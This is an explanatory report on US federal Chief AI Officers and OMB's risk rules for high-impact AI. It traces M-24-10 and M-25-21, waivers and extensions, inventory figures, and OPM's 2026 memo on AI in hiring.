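Brookings' *Where do chief AI officers go after federal service?*, an October 2026 study of 27 former officers, found that the job mostly reinforced their existing careers and seldom redirected them. That fits how agencies filled the posts, since someone who was already a data or IT executive could leave as one. Two departures follow this pattern. Taka Ariga, who led both data and AI at the Office of Personnel Management, now heads the company Sol Imagination, according to GovCIO Media's *Taka Ariga's Take on Scaling AI After Public Service*. GovCIO Media's *A Former CDC AI Chief's Advice for Navigating Careers Beyond Government* reports that Travis Hoppe, who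 came to AI through data science and became the first Chief AI Officer at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, now has the same title at GroundVue.

### The "super intelligence" order

Some of the officers have new titles because of *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order that Trump signed on 29 September. It directs agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "super intelligence" and "SI". GovCIO Media lists a chief SI officer at the Treasury and another at the FTC, which now has an "SI compliance plan". NASA has an acting chief data and super intelligence officer.

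The order appears to leave the duties of the officers and the council unchanged. Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, a lawyer's analysis published the next day, describes the immediate change as one of language. It applies to websites, reports, policy documents and other non-statutory documents, and agencies do not have to rewrite existing regulations or contracts. The order also uses a statutory definition of AI, so for now "super intelligence" includes even a simple program that makes predictions or recommendations. Neither Dickey nor Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, mentions any new task for the officers or any amendment to M-25-21.

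Agencies mix the two terms. Giella found both on federal websites in December. For example, an Energy Department announcement about "Super Intelligence" for science used "AI" in the descriptions of half of its 12 projects. Anyone searching for an agency's officer or compliance plan now has to try both terms.

The order gave the president's science and technology assistant 60 days, until 28 November 2026, to propose a legal definition of super intelligence and possible changes to the statutes that mention AI. If Congress adopted a narrower definition and applied it to the inventory law, agencies could have fewer systems to report.

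Trump has also set up a Super Intelligence Task Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. According to GovCIO Media, it advises on the government's AI strategy and handles relations with AI companies, consumers and other outside groups. Its work is closer to that of Biden's White House AI Council than to that of the Chief AI Officers, who still oversee how their own agencies use AI.

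## Risk rules for AI that affects rights or safety

The Chief AI Officers' most consequential decisions concern AI that could deprive someone of a job or benefit, or endanger their safety. M-24-10 put such uses into two categories, rights-impacting and safety-impacting. Agencies had to apply minimum practices to them or stop using the AI. Like the rest of the memorandum, these rules did not cover AI in national security systems. M-24-10 also exempted the intelligence agencies from the practices for their other AI, but encouraged them to follow them.

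### The two definitions

Young defined rights-impacting AI as AI whose output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action about a specific person or entity. The decision must have a legal, material, binding or similarly significant effect on one of these:

- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy;
- equal opportunities, including fair access to education, housing, credit and employment;
- access to critical government resources or services, such as healthcare and public housing.

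AI is safety-impacting if its output produces an action, or is a principal basis for a decision, that could significantly affect the safety of human life or well-being, the environment, critical infrastructure, or strategic assets such as classified information. The phrase "produces an action" covers machines that act without anyone making a decision, such as a self-driving truck.

M-24-10 did not define "principal basis", although both definitions depend on it. A decision can have more than one principal basis, so AI could qualify even when an official also weighed other evidence. Many tools fall somewhere between a model that rejects applicants by itself, which clearly qualifies, and a spell checker that an official uses on the rejection letters, which clearly doesn't.

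Appendix I of the memorandum reduced the room for argument by listing 14 purposes that agencies had to presume safety-impacting and 14 that they had to presume rights-impacting:

- **Safety:** controlling dams, power grids or nuclear reactors; protecting voting infrastructure; moving vehicles or workplace robots; detecting weapons; deciding whether to summon first responders.
- **Rights:** predicting crime or reoffending; assessing asylum seekers; measuring emotions; detecting cheating by students; screening tenants; deciding who gets benefits; advising on child custody.

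Medical diagnosis and treatment were on both lists, in identical words. The presumption also had a lower threshold than the definitions, covering any AI that would "control or significantly influence" the outcome of a listed activity, even if it was not a principal basis for the decision.

### Determinations, waivers and extensions

Agencies had to review every current and planned use of AI against the definitions. Suppose that in 2024 an agency was using a tool that scored job applications and rejected those below a cutoff. Pre-employment screening is on the rights list, so the agency had to presume that the tool was rights-impacting. If the tool did not yet meet the minimum practices, the agency had three ways to keep using it past 1 December 2024:

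- **A determination.** The Chief AI Officer could find that the tool did not meet the definition after all. That would be hard to justify here, because the score alone decides who is out. The officer would have a better case if staff read every application and used the scores only to decide which to read first.
- **A waiver.** The officer could exempt the tool from one or more practices, on the grounds that a practice would increase the overall risk to rights or safety or would be an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". An agency short of air traffic controllers might argue this if testing would halt its hiring for months.
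- **An extension.** OMB could give the agency up to one more year, with no renewal. The agency had to explain why it could not comply in time, how it would limit the risks in the meantime, and how it would eventually meet the rules.

Otherwise, it had to stop using the tool by the deadline.

The officer had to decide personally on each determination or waiver, after a risk assessment specific to the system and its setting. The officer also had to report determinations and waivers to OMB within 30 days, with the supporting evidence. One decision could cover a group of closely related tools if their risks were substantially identical.

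### The nine practices common to both categories

An agency had to complete three of the practices before it could use the AI. One was an impact assessment, which set out the tool's purpose and expected benefit, its risks, and the quality of its data. For the applicant-screening tool, the benefit might be fewer days to fill a job. If the vendor had trained the tool on data about people the agency had hired, the agency would have to ask whether those people were representative of current applicants. Young told agencies not to use AI whose benefits did not "meaningfully outweigh" its risks.

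The agency then had to test the tool in conditions close to real use. If the vendor didn't share its model, the agency could instead submit sample applications and study the scores. Finally, someone not directly involved in developing the tool had to review the assessment and the test results. This independent reviewer could be the Chief AI Officer, even one who had pushed the agency to buy the tool.

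Six practices continued for as long as the agency used the AI:

1. monitor its performance, its effects on rights and safety, and attempts to attack it;
2. have people review its risks at least once a year and after significant changes, with new tests;
3. reduce any new risks, or stop using the AI if they remain unacceptable;
4. train its operators, including to resist "automation bias", the tendency to trust a computer's suggestion over other evidence;
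5. identify decisions that the AI may not make without additional human oversight;
6. describe the AI in plain language in the public inventory, and notify people who use a service that relies on it.

Under the last of these, applicants would learn about the screening tool when they applied, and where feasible before it rejected them.

### The six extra practices for rights-impacting AI

For the screening tool, the agency also had to follow six practices that applied only to rights-impacting AI. It had to check whether the tool performed worse for some demographic groups, and whether it used other information as a stand-in for a protected trait, such as graduation year for approximate age. If the agency could not sufficiently reduce the risk of unlawful discrimination, it had to stop using the tool for decisions. It also had to consult the people affected, who might include job seekers and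 federal employee unions, and keep monitoring for discrimination after launch.

The other three practices gave applicants information or options they could use. The agency had to notify applicants the tool rejected, and tell them how to contact the agency and whether they had any right to appeal. Where practicable, it had to let them take their case to a person. It also had to offer a convenient way to opt out of the AI and have a person consider the application instead.

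The opt-out was the easiest of these protections for an agency to avoid. It did not apply to AI used solely for fraud, cybersecurity or criminal investigations. The agency's Chief AI Officer could also waive it if a human alternative would be less fair or if opt-outs would cause the agency "undue hardship". An agency with thousands of applicants per job could plausibly claim hardship.

### What agencies had done by the deadline

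OMB extended the compliance deadline for most rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI. FedScoop's *Federal government discloses more than 1,700 AI use cases* (2024) reports that the first version of the 2024 inventory listed 1,757 public AI uses at 37 agencies. Agencies had marked 227 of them (13%) as rights-impacting, safety-impacting or both, and 145 of those were at the Department of Veterans Affairs. The CIO Council's *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference* (2024) reports that 206 of the 227, or 91%, received extensions. Agencies most often wanted more time for independent evaluations, reducing emerging risks and impact assessments. When deciding whether to grant an extension, OMB considered whether taking the AI offline would interrupt critical government work.

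The federal chief information officer gave a more favorable account in *AI in Action* (Martorana, 2025), writing that OMB had granted extensions "in select cases", a phrase that understates the 91% figure. The same post reports that agencies had completed impact assessments for more than 80% of the uses in the two categories and independent evaluations for more than 70%. These figures are compatible with the number of extensions, since an agency that lacked even one practice needed more time. Protections for individuals were further behind. Just over half of the rights-impacting uses had no process for appealing or opting out, though some of those may have qualified for an exception or not yet been in operation.

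Late submissions raised the totals, so the 91% figure describes only the first version of the inventory. OMB's *2024 Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2025) lists 2,133 uses at 41 agencies as of 23 January 2025, including 351 classed as affecting rights or safety.

The number of waivers is less clear. OMB's *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024) told agencies to report their determinations, extensions and waivers, but the CIO Council's summary gives a total only for extensions. GSA's *AI compliance plan* (2025) states that GSA had issued no waivers and that any waiver would need approval from both its governance board and its Chief AI Officer, although M-24-10 required only the officer's approval.

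### Could agencies exempt themselves?

The civil liberties lawyer Amos Toh told Federal News Network that M-24-10 gave Chief AI Officers too much discretion to waive the practices and to decide whether AI was a principal basis for a decision. An officer who wanted to keep a tool running could do either without OMB's consent.

The officer had to report these determinations to OMB. As with waivers, the agency also had to certify them each year and publish a summary, though law or government policy could limit what it published. The summary would embarrass an agency with a weak justification only if someone read it and objected. An officer needed a formal determination only for purposes listed in Appendix I. An agency that decided an unlisted use met neither definition did not have to report or justify that decision separately.

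In 2024, agencies mostly asked OMB for extensions, and OMB granted them, which suggests that self-exemption was not the main problem that year. A full-year extension would have run until 1 December 2025, but OMB replaced the memorandum in April 2025, so some of the AI covered by extensions may never have had to meet the original rules.

### High-impact AI under M-25-21

In M-25-21, the Office of Management and Budget merged the two categories into one, high-impact AI. This is AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on any of six things:

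- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy;
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programs;
- access to critical government resources or services;
- human health and safety;
- critical infrastructure or public safety;
- strategic assets or resources.

The definition of high-impact AI no longer includes the environment. The new list of purposes presumed to be high-impact has 15 entries, some of which combine old ones. It leaves out elections, emotion detection, child custody and student monitoring, though AI used for these purposes is still high-impact if it meets the definition. Pre-employment screening for federal jobs is still on the list.

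OMB also narrowed the presumption, which now applies to AI that "serves as a principal basis" for a decision in a listed category. M-24-10 had covered AI that significantly influenced the outcome as well. The presumption is now nearly circular, because an agency has to apply the definition's main test to find out whether it should presume that the AI meets the definition.

The 15 practices became seven. The table shows what happened to the main safeguards.

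| Safeguard | M-24-10 | M-25-21 |
|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | Yes | Yes, with a cost analysis and the signature of the person accepting the risk |
| Testing before use | Yes | Yes |
| Independent review | A separate practice | Part of the impact assessment |
| Monitoring | Ongoing, with human review at least once a year | Ongoing, with periodic human review where feasible |
| Operator training and human oversight | Yes | Yes |
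| Discrimination checks | Separate practices for rights-impacting AI | Part of the impact assessment and monitoring |
| Public consultation | Agencies seek out affected communities (rights-impacting AI) | Agencies offer a way to send feedback, where appropriate |
| Notice to people using a service | Yes | No |
| Notice of an adverse decision | Rights-impacting AI | No |
| Human review and appeal | Rights-impacting AI, where practicable | All high-impact AI, when appropriate |
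| Opt-out | Rights-impacting AI, where practicable | Only in pilots, when possible |

The loss of notice weakens the right to appeal. Rejected applicants can still ask for human review, but they may not know that an AI tool was involved or that they have something to contest.

Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document that they had implemented the practices, and M-25-21 does not provide for extensions. It exempts pilots of limited scale and duration if the Chief AI Officer certifies them, though agencies must still apply the practices to these pilots where practicable. The intelligence agencies remain exempt.

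Waivers work much as before. Only the Chief AI Officer can grant one, on the same grounds, and must report it to OMB within 30 days. Determinations have become easier, since any "appropriate agency official" can now make one by writing to the Chief AI Officer, who can overrule it. The memorandum's main text requires the Chief AI Officer to give determinations to OMB only on request, but a table at the end lists them among the reports that agencies owe OMB. Agencies must still publish summaries of both waivers and determinations.

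### The 2025 inventory

The latest inventory, for 2025, lists more AI uses than the 2024 inventory, but a smaller share of them fall under the stricter rules. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counts more than 3,600 uses at 41 agencies. Of these uses, 445 (12.3%) were high-impact, compared with a final share of 16.5% for 2024.

The share could have fallen only because agencies added a lot of low-risk office software, so the study checked for reclassification by matching more than 1,000 uses across the two years by agency and name. Of those that agencies had marked as rights-impacting or safety-impacting in 2024, 175 (85%) became high-impact and 32 did not. The 32 include nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department, some of which help FBI field offices sort threats. Agencies justified more than half of the downgrades by saying the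 AI was not a "principal basis" for a decision, a phrase that neither memorandum defined. Another eight uses became high-impact after being in neither category in 2024. Most agencies therefore did not use the new category to escape the rules.

Missing information is a bigger problem. Brookings found that more than 85% of the high-impact uses in operation lacked some of the required details about how the agency was managing risk. The deadline for the practices themselves had not arrived in 2025, and outsiders cannot tell from a missing entry whether an agency lacked a safeguard, such as testing, or had only failed to report it.

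OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) asks agencies about their waivers. Its opening summary of agencies' duties omits determinations, which the previous year's instructions listed alongside waivers. The omission is unfortunate because a determination exempts a use from all of the practices, while a waiver may exempt it from only one.

### The personnel office's memo on hiring

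On 27 August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, gave agencies its view of AI in hiring. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, OPM director Scott Kupor (2026) accepts that résumé screening is on the list of uses presumed to be high-impact, but considers it generally not high-impact if an official independently reviews the application and bases the decision on that review. The AI can find and summarize the relevant parts of a résumé, as long as the full record justifies the decision.

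Kupor writes that an agency must treat a use as high-impact if officials just ratify the AI's output. The cutoff tool in the earlier example would still need the minimum practices because it rejects people whose applications nobody has read. A version that summarized each application for an official to check probably would not need them. Even AI that scores or ranks candidates can fall outside the high-impact category if an official certifies the result and can trace each score to the agency's rating criteria and the applicant's answers.

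An official must report each such conclusion in writing to the Chief AI Officer, and the memo provides sample wording. OPM consulted OMB, but the memo gives OPM's views, and M-25-21 prevails if the two conflict. Other hiring laws, including those on veterans' preference and disability, still apply to AI outside the high-impact category. Agencies must also continue to let applicants they find ineligible seek reconsideration through existing channels.

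In *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*, Adam Starr, OPM's chief information officer, makes the case for the memo. He writes that agencies were "overly cautious" and often assumed that any AI in hiring was high-impact. An HR employee who tries AI takes the blame if it goes wrong, while others in the agency benefit from faster hiring. The government takes an average of 87 days to hire someone, against a target of 80.

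Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, welcomed the clearer instructions but objected to how OPM had treated applicant evaluation. Anex-Ries argued that summaries and recommendations about a candidate will probably strongly influence who gets the job, yet the safeguards would not apply (Alder, 2026, *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring*).

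This objection is hard to answer because the memo depends on officials reaching their own conclusions after seeing the AI's. Automation bias makes that difficult, and so does the time pressure that leads an agency to buy the tool. Kupor also lets agencies use sampling and quality checks to establish that the AI is accurate enough for officials to rely on. An official who relies on the tool because it did well in a sample is unlikely to read every application closely, and one who does will save less time.

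M-24-10 would have allowed a similar argument, since it used the same "principal basis" test. But the Chief AI Officer would have had to make the determination personally and send it to OMB within 30 days.

CBS News' *AI interviews rolling out for some federal government hires, sources say* describes a pilot that uses AI agents to interview applicants to the Tech Force, a program that brings private-sector technologists into government for two years. The agents ask standardized questions, then record and summarize the answers for hiring managers to evaluate. The pilot could fall outside the minimum practices if the Chief AI Officer certified it under the pilot exemption, or if the agency determined that managers based each decision on their own review of the recordings.
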